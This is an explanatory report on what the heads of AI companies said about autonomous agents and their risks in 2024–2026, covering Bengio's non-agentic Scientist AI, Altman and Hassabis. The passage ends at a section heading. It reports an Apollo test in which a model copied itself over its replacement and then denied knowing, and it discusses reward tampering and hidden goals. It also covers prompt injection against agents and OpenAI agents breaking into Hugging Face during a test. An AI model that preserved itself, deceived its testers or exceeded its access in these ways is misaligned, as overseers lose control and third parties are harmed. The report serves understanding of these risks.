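# What the heads of frontier AI companies have said about autonomous agents and their risks, 2024–2026

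## AI agents, non-agentic AI and the leaders whose statements are examined

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by taking actions, such as using software, with little human direction. Between 2024 and 2026, the heads of five companies that train highly capable AI models promised agents that would do people's work. The companies are OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI, which was called xAI until July 2026. Most of these leaders also warned that AI acting on its own could escape human control. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI, has proposed avoiding this danger by building powerful AI that is not an agent.

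Slowing AI development and giving up autonomy are separate concessions, so a leader who accepts a slower pace has not said anything about autonomy. A company can take longer over its next model and still intend it to act alone for days, or hurry to build one that only answers questions.

### One task at three levels of autonomy

Suppose someone wants to eat out on Friday. A model could recommend a restaurant and leave the decision to the person. It could find a table, show the person the details and book it once they approve. Or it could manage the person's diary, find a free Friday and a friend in town, book a table without being asked, move a conflicting meeting and email the colleague to apologise.

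The same model could do all three with different degrees of autonomy, which is how much the system decides and does before a person has a say. The recommender has almost none. The diary manager has a good deal and is plainly an agent. Most products will fall somewhere in between, such as a diary manager that books any table under $100 and asks about the rest. Even when the system asks for approval, a person who clicks "yes" on forty bookings a day without reading them has little control over what it does.

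*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, February 2025), the paper that set out the non-agentic alternative, defines agency more formally. Under its definition, agents observe their environment and act in it to achieve goals, and their degree of agency varies along three dimensions. The first is affordances, the actions open to a system. A person with locked-in syndrome may be highly intelligent but has no affordances. The second is goal-directedness, which means favouring one outcome over another. A chess program is goal-directed because it is designed to favour winning over losing, while a classifier that only learns the frequencies in its data is not. The third is intelligence, which covers knowledge and the ability to reason with it.

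Capability and autonomy are different. A chess program that can beat every human only proposes moves, while a mediocre email assistant with permission to send and delete messages could cause far more trouble. Capability and autonomy tend to rise together, since people give longer jobs to systems that can finish them. Bengio (2025), in *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, a talk given that April, pointed to measurements by the evaluation group METR, which times how long a human needs for the tasks that the best AI systems can complete. That length had doubled about every seven months over five years. METR measures what systems can do alone, but companies and their customers decide whether to let them do it.

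### Why Bengio and colleagues trace loss of control to agency

Their argument starts with the difficulty of giving a machine the right goal. Developers mostly train AI by reinforcement learning, in which the system earns a numerical reward for good behaviour, and by imitation of human writing. A reward can have a flaw that nobody notices. For example, an AI rewarded for reducing the prevalence of deadly diseases could score perfectly by eliminating all life. Even a correct reward can teach the wrong goal. In one experiment they cite, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin at the end of a video-game level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. It had learned to reach the end of the level, which during training had looked the same as learning to collect the coin.

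In the authors' argument, nearly any goal gives an agent a reason to gather resources and influence and to stay switched on, since it can achieve nothing once people shut it down. An agent weaker than its operators would do best to hide a conflicting goal until they could no longer stop it, while a stronger one could simply resist. The authors doubt that a bargain between people and such an agent would last, because these bargains hold only while neither side is sure of winning a conflict.

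Reinforcement learning adds another problem, which the paper illustrates with a bear. A trainer can teach a cub tricks by rewarding it with fish, but the grown bear is able to take the fish for itself. An AI's reward is a number in a computer's memory, and an agent that could overwrite that number would collect the maximum reward without doing any of its tasks. It would then also have a reason to keep people from undoing the change. The paper draws on earlier work by Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne, who argued that under mild assumptions the best possible reward-maximising strategy is to tamper in this way. Their result describes an ideal maximiser, and much of the disagreement about these risks is over how closely a trained neural network resembles one.

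Imitation offers no escape, in their view. Humans are agents, and human writing is full of self-preservation and deceit for a model to learn.

In early 2025 the experimental support came from staged tests. In his talk, Bengio described one by Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception. A model found a note in its files that a new version was about to replace it. It copied itself over the new version, and when the tester asked what had happened, it claimed not to know. Bengio said that nobody had asked it to preserve itself, but stressed that these were controlled experiments and that nothing had really escaped. Such tests show that the behaviour can occur, but are poor evidence of how often it would occur in ordinary use.

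The last step in the argument links loss of control to agency. This step matters most for what company leaders are willing to give up. Bengio grants that an AI with no goals can make a fatal mistake, but argues that taking control away from humanity would require many coordinated actions over a long period, which a system without goals would have no reason to carry out. Bengio and colleagues claim that a system needs intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness together to pose this danger, so removing any one of them would deal with most kinds of loss-of-control risk. Bengio thought it unlikely that anyone would halt the growth of intelligence, which left goal-directedness as the one to remove.

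The paper appeals to the precautionary principle, under which restraint is justified when a harm would be extreme and its likelihood is unknown, and does not estimate the probability of catastrophe. Readers who think the likelihood is tiny will not find this compelling. There is also a financial incentive to build agents, because software has to plan and act to replace a worker. The paper cites an estimate by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that human-level AI would be worth about 10 quadrillion dollars.

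### Scientist AI as first proposed

Bengio and colleagues proposed a two-part alternative called Scientist AI. It is intelligent but has no goals, and the only action it can take is to answer a question with a probability.

The first part, the world model, generates theories about what causes what and gives each theory T a weight:

weight of T ∝ (probability of the data if T is true) × (prior probability of T)

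The prior favours simplicity. It halves with every extra bit of information needed to state the theory, so that of two theories that fit the data equally well, one that is ten bits longer gets 1/1,024 of the weight. The second part, the inference machine, takes a question X and a possible answer Y and averages over all the theories:

P(Y given X) = sum over T of P(Y given X and T) × (normalised weight of T)

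Nobody can compute that sum exactly for interesting questions because there are too many theories. A neural network would learn to approximate it, partly from examples that the world model generates.

The averaging is meant to prevent overconfidence. Suppose the diary manager proposes to cancel "Dr Shah, 4 pm" to make room for dinner. Two explanations fit the diary equally well: Dr Shah is a colleague with a doctorate, or a cardiologist. Ordinary training can leave a network committed to either one. If cancelling is harmless in the first case and has an 80% chance of doing harm in the second, Scientist AI should report a 40% chance of harm. A person who tolerates a 1% risk would then want the cancellation blocked.

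The Scientist AI design also separates what people write from what is true. Bengio gives the example of a job applicant who says "I agree with you". The applicant may mean it, or may just want the job. A language model learns to produce the sentence, whereas Scientist AI would record that the applicant said it and estimate the probability of each explanation. Bengio compared current models to actors trained to imitate or please people, and Scientist AI to a psychologist trying to understand them.

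Several features are meant to keep the system from developing goals. Training uses a fixed objective with no feedback from the outside world, so the system cannot improve its score by changing that world. Each question has one correct probability, so the system cannot choose between answers based on their effects. It keeps no memory between questions. A published forecast, such as one about an election, can help bring about the result it predicts, so users can also ask the system to assume that nobody will see its answer.

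The authors foresaw three uses:

- Science. The system would weigh competing theories and suggest the experiments most likely to tell them apart. People would run the experiments and feed back the results.
- A guardrail, meaning a separate system that estimates whether an agent's proposed action is harmful and can block it. The authors wanted to start by adapting existing language models and later replace them with a Scientist AI trained from scratch.
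- Research into safer AI. An untrustworthy agent helping to design its successor could slip in a back door that its developers would miss. The authors hoped that a system without goals could help to settle whether anyone can build a safe superintelligent agent at all.

Of the uses proposed for Scientist AI, the guardrail is the most immediately relevant to companies that already sell agents. Predicting whether an agent's action will hurt someone requires knowledge but not goals, so the checker need not share the agent's weaknesses. "We can't have the prison guard be deceptive," Bengio said in the April talk. He presented the idea again in a later conference talk, *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI*, and has since argued the case with company leaders and revised the proposal in 2026. Support for "Scientist AI" can mean adding a guardrail while continuing to sell agents, such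 as diary managers, or building Scientist AI instead of agents.

In 2025 this was a research plan. The paper acknowledged that the inference methods had worked only on narrow problems with short theories. Their strongest guarantees held only as computing power grew without limit. The plan also required a guardrail at least as capable as the agent it monitors, and building one would be a major project in itself.

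A more awkward problem is that people can easily turn a non-agentic system into an agent. Someone could ask Scientist AI what to do next to reach a goal, carry out the answer, report what happened and ask again. A short program that runs this loop would turn the restaurant recommender into the diary manager. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude that technical measures will not be enough without security, law and international agreements. Non-agentic AI therefore stays non-agentic only as long as the people who control it, who would include the heads of the companies, leave it that way.

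### The five companies and their leaders

Sam Altman is chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Dario Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Mark Zuckerberg is chief executive of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. The other two companies changed during 2026.

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, no longer runs it. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, reported the change in Fortune on 5 August, as part of a restructuring that followed delayed models and several prominent departures. Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then the lab's chief technology officer, took over. AFP's *Google Shakes up AI Division as DeepMind Chief Shifts Role* (2026) gives his title as senior vice president. Reports from November 2026 call him the lab's "chief", which describes his job rather than his title. According to Hürriyet Daily News'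 *Turkish engineer named to lead Google DeepMind*, he oversees the Gemini models and the lab's frontier research, and reports to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent Alphabet. Hassabis handed over daily operations and became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet. He therefore made any statements before August 2026 as head of the lab, and any later ones as a senior figure who no longer directs its everyday work.

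Elon Musk founded xAI and later merged it into SpaceX, the rocket company he also heads. The merger came about five months before the AI business took the name SpaceXAI in July 2026, according to *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (Moon, 2026). Musk had said in May that xAI would stop being a separate company, according to *马斯克AI公司更名，正式变为SpaceXAI* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news item based on a Business Insider report. On 4 October, Musk posted that the unit would become SpaceXSI, after President Donald Trump began urging people to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Reuters, *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI*, 2026). Statements from before July 2026 are attributed here to xAI, and later ones to SpaceXAI.

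### How much a statement proves

A signed essay or recorded interview is the best evidence of what a leader has said, because it contains the leader's own words, which anyone can check in context. Paraphrase is weaker evidence, as coverage of the Google reshuffle shows. Fortune's headline described Hassabis as stepping down, while ANI's *Alphabet's AI Leadership Overhaul* (2026) described him as "elevated" to chief scientist. Both headlines are about the same announcement but give readers different ideas of what happened to him.

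Second-hand reports need to be labelled as such. The Chinese item quoting Musk's remark in May, for example, passed through two newsrooms and a translation. It can support the claim that Musk announced the merger of the businesses, but not an argument about his exact words.

A safety researcher's post or a company policy can show what the company does, sometimes more reliably than its chief executive's speeches, but it does not show that the chief executive agrees. The leaders' own statements are not always candid, because they sell agents, raise money to build them and lobby the governments that might restrict them. A promise or a warning therefore counts for more when it goes against the speaker's interests.

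## Sam Altman: agents as workers and researchers

Altman has predicted that agents will do ordinary jobs alongside people and that they will do AI research, including the research that leads to better agents. He has also called agents the most consequential safety challenge that OpenAI has faced. He wants to meet that challenge by releasing agents gradually and learning from what goes wrong, which makes selling them part of his approach to safety.

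### The case for agents

The best-known prediction comes from *Reflections*, an essay that Altman (2025) posted on his blog in the first week of January 2025. He wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build artificial general intelligence, or AGI. He also wrote, hedging with "we believe" and "may", that in 2025 the first AI agents might "join the workforce" and "materially change the output of companies".

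Altman treats the ability to act as a requirement for AGI, which OpenAI set out to build. At the TED conference in April 2025, the interviewer, Chris Anderson, asked him why ChatGPT was not already AGI. In The Singju Post's *Transcript of OpenAI's Sam Altman on the future of AI*, Altman answers that ChatGPT could not keep learning, and that nobody could yet give it a task from their job and have it click around the internet, phone someone, look through files and finish. By that standard, a model that only answers questions would fall short of AGI, however brilliant its answers were.

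In *Three Observations*, published on 9 February 2025, Altman argued that a model's intelligence grows roughly with the logarithm of the resources spent on it, so each equal gain requires a multiple of the resources used for the last. He also argued that each gain is worth far more than the one before, and that the price of any given level of AI falls about tenfold a year. At that rate, an agent that costs $1,000 a day to run would cost $10 a day two years later.

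Altman then asked readers to imagine a software agent that could do most of what an engineer with a few years' experience can do, on tasks of up to a couple of days. It would not have the biggest new ideas, would need a lot of supervision, and would be surprisingly bad at some things. One such agent would make little difference to a large company, but a company can run many copies. Altman went on to imagine 1,000 of them, or a million, in every field of knowledge work.

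The need for supervision complicates this picture. If one person can supervise ten such agents, a million agents need 100,000 supervisors. The economic promise is much greater if agents need less human attention as they improve, which means giving them more autonomy. Altman did not say this in the essay, but it gives any company selling agents a strong reason to reduce supervision.

By June 2025, Altman was describing agents as already at work. On a panel with the chief executive of Snowflake, a data company, he compared AI to an intern who can work for a couple of hours and said he expected it to become more like an experienced engineer who can work for a couple of days, according to Fortune's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says AI is ready for entry-level jobs* (Fore, 2025). Constellation Research's *OpenAI's enterprise business surging, says Altman* quotes him more fully. He described people who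 say their job is now to assign work to agents and check its quality, as they would with a team of fairly junior employees, but added that this was "not evenly distributed yet". Fortune's headline is much stronger than these remarks.

About a week later, Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that 2025 had already brought agents capable of "real cognitive work". He expected systems that could work out novel insights to arrive in 2026, and possibly robots that could do tasks in the physical world in 2027. By January 2026 he was telling developers that an engineer's job was moving from writing code to directing models that write it, according to *Altman sets out OpenAI roadmap for future AI co-workers* (Tarre, 2026).

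Altman's argument for gradual release is older than the agents. In an earlier essay, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, he argued that a gradual transition gives people and governments time to see the benefits and harms for themselves, adapt the economy and write regulation "while the stakes are relatively low". *Reflections* goes further and calls gradual release the best way to make an AI system safe. Under this approach, the developer releases a limited system, learns how it fails, fixes it and releases a somewhat stronger one.

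Gradual release works only if each step is small enough that people can survive the new system's failures, and if lessons from weak systems carry over to strong ones. If weak agents hide goals that conflict with people's, as Bengio and colleagues fear, years of good behaviour at low stakes would be little evidence of what a stronger agent will do. Gradual release is much better suited to failures that aren't hidden, such as misreading a web page or falling for a trick.

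### Did agents join the workforce in 2025?

A year later, the computer scientist and writer Cal Newport concluded in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* that the prediction had failed. He took it to mean that a manager could assign a project to an agent as they would to an employee. He granted that coding agents had become very good at multi-step programming problems, but said nothing comparable had arrived for other kinds of work. OpenAI's product chief, Kevin Weil, had talked of agents filling out paperwork and booking hotel rooms, but Newport describes a case in which OpenAI's ChatGPT agent spent 14 minutes failing to pick a value from a drop-down menu on a property website.

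Newport also quotes Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, who complained of "overpredictions" in the industry and thought "Decade of the Agent" a more accurate label than the year of the agent. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, told Newport that the technology behind these agents would never deliver what the companies had promised.

This evidence is one anecdote and two opinions, and none of it covers programming, where Altman had said agents would be particularly important. Two studies from 2026 measured what happened in programming.

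*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer had told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their output within a year. Output was measured by the number of merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that have passed review. The researchers compared each developer's monthly pull requests before and after they started using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. Simply comparing users with non-users would have been misleading, because the early adopters were already far more productive than everyone else.

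Developers' output roughly doubled, but not until April 2026. An individual developer's output rose by about 12% when they first used the tools, then kept climbing and reached double after about nine months of use. The share of pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written went from almost nothing to around 90%, rising fastest after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Working longer explained at most a fifth of the gain, and the share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise. The company paid for unlimited use of commercial coding tools, so He and colleagues treat their result as an upper bound rather than a typical case.

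They also found that the extra work fell to reviewers, who each handled about twice as many pull requests as before. Automated review soon covered more of the code than human review did, and the remaining human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. These reviewers were becoming like the person who clicks "yes" on forty restaurant bookings a day. The company's order was about output, but it also led to more autonomy for the agents because people no longer had time to check them.

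An increase in pull requests may not bring an equal increase in finished software, though. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the code-hosting site, to compare those who took up AI tools with similar developers who did not. Autocomplete raised the number of saved code changes by 40%. The cumulative gain was 140% with interactive agents and 180% with autonomous agents. But the number of projects rose by only 50% and the number of software releases by 30%. MIT Sloan adds that more apps reached the popular app stores without a matching rise in downloads or user reviews.

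The drop from the increase in code to the increase in releases is even steeper for interactive agents alone. IT Brew reports that the study found 741% more lines of code, 65% more pull requests and 20% more releases.

The researchers attribute this to "weak links", the stages of production that still depend on people. Suppose a release takes ten days, four for writing code and six for deciding what to build, testing and review. If AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast, coding takes about a day and a half and the whole release nearly seven and a half days, so the team ships about 35% more. Those numbers are invented, but an increase of 180% in one stage can shrink to about 30% at the end in the same way, even when both are measured correctly.

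Altman's forecast was therefore more accurate in programming than Newport's verdict suggests, and less accurate elsewhere. Software companies were using some agents in 2025, which is all that his cautious "may see the first" requires. The second half of his sentence, about agents materially changing the output of companies, is harder to defend for 2025. Even at a company with every advantage, code output did not double until the following spring, and the larger study found a much smaller effect on what developers released.

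Newport's wider conclusion that nobody knows how to build digital employees has held up poorly, and so has Marcus's "never". Both came before agents took over writing most of the code at the company studied by He and colleagues. Altman's predictions seem to have been premature by some months for programming, and by longer for hotel bookings and paperwork.

### Automating AI research

Altman's second prediction matters more for questions of control. In *The Gentle Singularity* he wrote that perhaps nothing about advanced AI is as significant as its use to speed up AI research. If AI could do a decade's research in a year, or in a month, the rate of progress would be quite different. He called the tools of 2025 a "larval version of recursive self-improvement". Recursive self-improvement means AI doing a growing share of the work of building its successors. The 2025 version was larval because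 the tools helped people make better AI but did not rewrite themselves.

In late October 2025, Altman wrote in a post that OpenAI's internal goals were to have an automated AI research "intern" by September 2026, running on hundreds of thousands of chips, and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. "We may totally fail at this goal," he wrote, but he said the possible effects were so large that the public ought to know about the targets (the post is reproduced in Kellogg 2025, *Bluesky Thread*). In a livestream the day before, he had preferred the 2028 target to any definition of AGI, a term he called "hugely overloaded", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*.

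In March 2026, *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) described that goal as OpenAI's "North Star", and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, spoke of a whole research lab inside a data centre. In July, Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, told The Information that he would choose the company's latest model over a human research intern for most tasks.

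On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached the first target, which it had set itself and judged by its own definition and measurements. *Research acceleration* (2026) defines a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This resembles the junior software agent Altman imagined in February 2025, which also needed direction and worked for a couple of days at a time.

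The most quoted figure from the announcement is that OpenAI's research organisation uses 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. OpenAI added up the hours that agents ran, divided by eight to get standard workdays, and compared the total with the workdays of its staff. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) described the result as agents producing more than three days of research output for each day that the human researchers work, although OpenAI had measured the agents' running time rather than their output.

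The figure therefore measures running time, not results. A researcher who works an eight-hour day and keeps four agents going for six hours each has used 24 agent-hours, or three agent-workdays. The total would be the same whether the agents made a discovery or spent all that time on a bug that a colleague could have fixed in ten minutes. Agents can run overnight and several at a time, so the figure can rise quickly without research speeding up as much. As recently as May, the agents' total was below the humans'.

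OpenAI published other measurements that come closer to results:

- In mid-August the median researcher, ranked by use of agents, was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices outside customers pay. At the 90th percentile the figure was more than $7,000.
- Researchers were running more experiments each than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. The company's supply of computing power had also grown a great deal, which would allow more experiments with or without agents.
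- Fewer researchers were asking colleagues for technical help. One team that used to hold office hours for troubleshooting had stopped.
- Between January and July agents generally became more successful at the tasks that researchers gave them. Another AI system judged the successes, and OpenAI counted only tasks whose outcome it could establish.

People were still heavily involved. They intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. By OpenAI's definition, an intern handles some tasks that take a few days. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. OpenAI also expected its overall progress to grow more slowly than these numbers, because the work that is hardest to automate becomes the bottleneck. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found much the same thing among ordinary programmers.

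The announcement gives good evidence that agents have become part of daily research at OpenAI, but much weaker evidence of how much they have sped it up. In September 2026, OpenAI was still describing firm limits on autonomy, with people choosing research priorities, judging which results to pursue, and deciding whether to scale up, pause or release a system. The company said it did not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely. It also said that it would slow or stop work on systems it could not safeguard, and that it had paused some training that summer after its agents broke into another company's systems.

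The announcement has no named author, so it is better evidence of OpenAI's position than of Altman's own thinking, though the targets are his. A "true automated AI researcher" would presumably need fewer interventions than an intern, and the 2028 target commits the company to trying to build one.

### What Altman has warned about

Altman gave his clearest warning about agents in the TED interview of 11 April 2025. Anderson had tried to book a restaurant with Operator, an early OpenAI agent that could use websites. It worked until it needed his credit card, and he declined to continue. Anderson cited the warning about agents that Bengio had given at the same conference, and asked how OpenAI could release them and still keep them from going too far.

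Altman first replied that anyone who was uneasy could phone the restaurant instead. Anderson pointed out that somebody else might send an agent out to rewrite the internet. Altman agreed, saying that AI systems were going to be clicking around the internet whether or not everyone was comfortable with it. He called this "the most interesting and consequential safety challenge we have yet faced" and said mistakes do more harm once an AI has access to a person's systems and information. Earlier in the interview, he had listed biological terrorism, cyberattacks, and models that improve themselves and cause "some sort of loss of control" among the big risks.

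Altman told Anderson that advanced AI was going to happen, like a discovery in physics that the world now knows about. He said people should embrace it with caution but without fear, or others who used AI would overtake them. He did not conclude that OpenAI should hold back agents as a class. Someone who thinks agents are inevitable can take the danger seriously and still see little point in refusing to build them.

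OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which could browse websites, run code and use a customer's email and calendar, on 17 July 2025. Altman said he would describe it to his own family as "cutting edge and experimental" and would not yet use it for high-stakes purposes or with much personal information, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI just launched its new ChatGPT agent*. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns users not to trust ChatGPT agent* reports his warning that attackers might trick agents into handing over private information or taking harmful actions "in ways we can't predict". He advised users to give an agent only the access that a task requires. If a user told it to read their email and do whatever needed doing, he warned, it could follow instructions in a malicious message.

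This trick is called prompt injection. An attacker hides instructions in a web page or an email, perhaps in text that a human reader cannot see, and the agent obeys them as if they came from its user. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) described several defences. OpenAI had trained the agent to ask permission before actions with real consequences, such as a purchase, and to refuse high-risk tasks, such as bank transfers. The user had to watch while the agent did some tasks, including sending email. OpenAI still judged the overall risk to be higher than with its earlier agent.

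Few companies tell customers on launch day not to trust a product with anything important, and these cautions go against Altman's commercial interest. They also put much of the burden of avoiding harm on the customer. Altman defended the launch as "learning from contact with reality", with society, the technology and its safeguards developing together. The Decoder replied that, with hundreds of millions of ChatGPT users, learning this way would almost certainly mean real victims.

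Gradual release is also hard to reconcile with the plan Altman had set out a month earlier in *The Gentle Singularity*. He suggested first solving the alignment problem, meaning robustly guaranteeing that AI systems act on what people really want over the long term, and only then making superintelligence cheap and widely available. Altman could answer that ChatGPT agent was nowhere near superintelligent. But *The Gentle Singularity* does not explain how anyone would know when alignment was solved, and OpenAI has since released stronger agents without claiming to have solved it.

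### "A good product is a safe product"

Altman thinks OpenAI can sell agents and keep them safe mainly because customers will insist on safety. He told Anderson that safety and capability are becoming a single dimension, because "a good product is a safe product". He argued that nobody will use an agent that might empty their bank account or delete their data, so OpenAI cannot move faster than its ability to make agents trustworthy. He compared the public's unease to his parents' warning never to type a credit card number into a website, a fear that eased after companies built systems to catch fraud.

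The argument is sound for the harm he chose. An emptied bank account hurts the customer, who will notice quickly and know what to blame. Card fraud also shows up on a statement, and banks often have to refund it, which gives them a reason to prevent it.

The argument fails when the harm falls on someone other than the customer. Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid* that OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent with a warning that it might help novices create biological threats. A customer who wanted that help would be satisfied with an agent that provided it, and the victims would have had no say in the purchase. To its credit, OpenAI switched on its strongest biological safeguards even though it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice. But it did so under its Preparedness Framework, an internal policy on dangerous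 capabilities, and not because of customers. Altman also relied on the framework when Anderson asked him about a person who sends out an agent to spread hatred and about an agent that copies itself everywhere to get its job done.

Customers can also be happy with a product that is bad for them. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman describes social media feeds as misaligned AI because they excel at keeping people scrolling by exploiting short-term preferences at the expense of long-term ones. These feeds are also among the most successful products ever sold. An agent that hid its goals would be an even harder case.

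People want agents that are safe, but they also want fewer interruptions. In its launch post for ChatGPT agent, OpenAI said it expected to keep adjusting how much user oversight the agent required, to make it more useful while keeping it safe. Removing an approval will please most customers on most days. The removal will matter only in the rare case where the approval would have stopped a harmful action, and customers who have never experienced such a case have no reason to miss the approval.

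The argument does not apply to OpenAI's research agents, because they have no customers. The company builds them, runs them and decides how far to trust them, often before the public knows that a model exists. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. Hugging Face had not chosen to use them. Altman still told Axios that September that it had "all gone quite well so far", though he added that the challenge gets harder as models become more capable (*Sam Altman's sobering siren*, 2026).

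By April 2026 Altman had a different answer to some of these problems. In OpenAI's *Sam Altman on Building the Future of AI* (2026), a recorded discussion, he said early thinking about AI safety had assumed there would be very few AIs, so making those few behave would be enough. He now expected a great many, including open-source models that nobody could withdraw, and said one careful company could not protect the world from models made by others. He said society would need its own defences, and AI companies could help by giving trusted defenders early access to new models. He also wanted systems for detecting new pathogens, and treatments that could follow quickly. He said OpenAI still had to align its own systems.

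This is a better reply to the problem of third parties because it does not depend on the victims being anyone's customers. However, it assumes that capable AI will be widespread and requires everyone else to prepare for it. Altman's example was a power plant running software that nobody has understood for 20 years and nobody can patch. Its operators would have to find and fix the flaws before someone else's AI found them.

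## Demis Hassabis: useful agents and the risk of losing control

Since 2025, Hassabis has repeatedly warned in interviews that bad actors could misuse AI and that people could lose control of AI systems as they become more agentic. Over the same period, Google DeepMind turned agents from a research subject into products, a change Hassabis welcomed. He has said he would prefer AI to develop more slowly if other companies slowed down too.

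### The two risks

In February 2025, a month after responding at Davos to Bengio's case for non-agentic AI, Hassabis told Axios that powerful agentic systems "are going to be built" because they will be more useful, economically and scientifically. He added that they would also be more powerful in the wrong hands. Altman treats advanced AI as inevitable because the science is already known, while Hassabis points to demand. This is a slightly weaker claim, since governments sometimes restrict things people want to buy. Hassabis wanted international rules for AI but thought the world's record on climate change was a bad sign.

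By June Hassabis was naming both misuse and loss of control as risks. *Google’s DeepMind CEO says there are bigger risks to worry about*, a CNN report by Eadicicco and Stewart, describes the second as a lack of guardrails to keep autonomous models under control. Hassabis called both risks important, but the remarks it quotes are mostly about how to keep powerful systems from bad actors while letting everyone else use them. In the same interview he looked forward to a "universal AI assistant" that would go everywhere with its user, do their admin and recommend books, films and maybe even friends.

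In December 2025 Hassabis said misuse of AI for cyberattacks on energy and water systems was "probably almost already happening now", though maybe not yet with very sophisticated AI, according to Axios' *Transformative AI is coming, and so are the risks* (2025). He called the chance of an advanced system escaping its guardrails "non-zero", which could mean almost any probability.

Hassabis was more insistent at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, where he told the BBC that research on the threats "needs to be done urgently" and called for "robust guardrails" against the most serious dangers from autonomous systems (The Daily Ittefaq, 2026). Mugglehead's *Google DeepMind CEO warns of peril should we lose control of AI* describes the second risk as autonomous systems doing things that nobody intended as they become smarter and more independent. This description includes an agent deleting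 the wrong folder as well as an AI resisting shutdown, though mistakes like the first are much easier to notice and fix.

Hassabis also said in India that AI could not yet make coherent long-term plans (The Tribune, *"Today's AI cannot make long-term coherent plans," says DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis*, 2026). Companies selling agents are trying to remove this weakness, but it also protects against the takeover that Bengio fears, which depends on such plans.

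Over these eighteen months, Hassabis described misuse as an increasingly near risk but still treated loss of control as a future one. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), in July 2026 he called current AI-driven cyber risks "warning shots" and said that within 18 months open-source models beyond any government's control could have the same cyber capabilities and pose far graver biological and nuclear threats. That same month, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he wrote that safeguards to control "increasingly agentic, recursively self-improving systems" would be needed "on the horizon". He gave no date, although he thought AGI was probably only a few years away.

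### From AlphaGo to Gemini Spark

Hassabis had been building agents for many years before he started selling them. In May 2026 a journalist asked him about Gemini Spark, Google's new agent, and he replied that "AlphaGo was an agent", as were DeepMind's earlier systems for playing Atari games (Fast Company Middle East's *Demis Hassabis isn’t shying away from AI’s biggest questions* (2026)). AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in 2016. The Atari system learned to play Pong using only the pixels on the screen, after losing every game 21–0 for a long time.

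Both were agents in Bengio's sense, but their affordances were very limited. AlphaGo could only place stones on a board, so the worst it could do was lose a game. DeepMind's record with game-playing agents shows that it knows how to train a system to pursue a goal, but is little help in judging whether an agent with access to someone's email will pursue the right one.

AlphaFold, the DeepMind system that won Hassabis a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, is the company's most celebrated system, and it is not an agent. It predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence and gives a confidence score for each part. Scientists decide what to do with the prediction. This is close to the first use that Bengio and colleagues foresaw for Scientist AI, except that AlphaFold covers a single scientific problem.

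In a talk at Stanford in May 2026, which McDowell (2026) published as a transcript, Hassabis said he would have liked to build AGI slowly in a shared research facility, perhaps one like CERN, the European physics laboratory. AGI might then have arrived ten years later, and in the meantime researchers would have used parts of the work to build more specialised systems like AlphaFold and to cure diseases. He blamed chatbots for ending that plan. He said the one scientific surprise of the past 15 years was how much a model could learn from language on the internet without having to act in the world. That started the race by giving companies a product they could improve with money and engineering.

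Hassabis's preferred path would have given people a decade of benefits from AI that mostly answered scientific questions. He contrasted specialised systems with general ones, not with agents, and the AGI at the end of that path could still have been an agent.

By 2026 Hassabis was promoting agents as products. In an interview at Davos that January, he said the industry had talked a lot about delegating whole tasks to agents, and that "maybe by the end of this year, we'll really start seeing that" (Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator’s dilemma* (2026)). In May Google launched its agent Gemini Spark, at first for subscribers to a $100-a-month plan. Spark runs around the clock on Google's computers and connects only to apps the user has authorised. At launch it worked only with Google's own services. Hassabis compared it favourably with OpenClaw, a popular open-source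 agent. He called OpenClaw "very insecure" and said he had not used it for anything real because it might leak everything.

Hassabis promised Spark's users "full control over what it has access to". This is a useful limit, but it doesn't control what the agent decides to do with that access. An agent that has been given access to someone's calendar, for example, could still cancel an appointment they wanted to keep.

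Like Altman, Hassabis expects customers to reward safety. He told Fortune that banks, insurers and health companies would want guarantees about what their AI systems will do. These customers are more demanding than someone using an agent to book a restaurant, since they can hire experts to test a product and can write penalties into a contract. But as with Altman's argument, pressure from customers doesn't protect third parties.

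### A "practice run" for AGI

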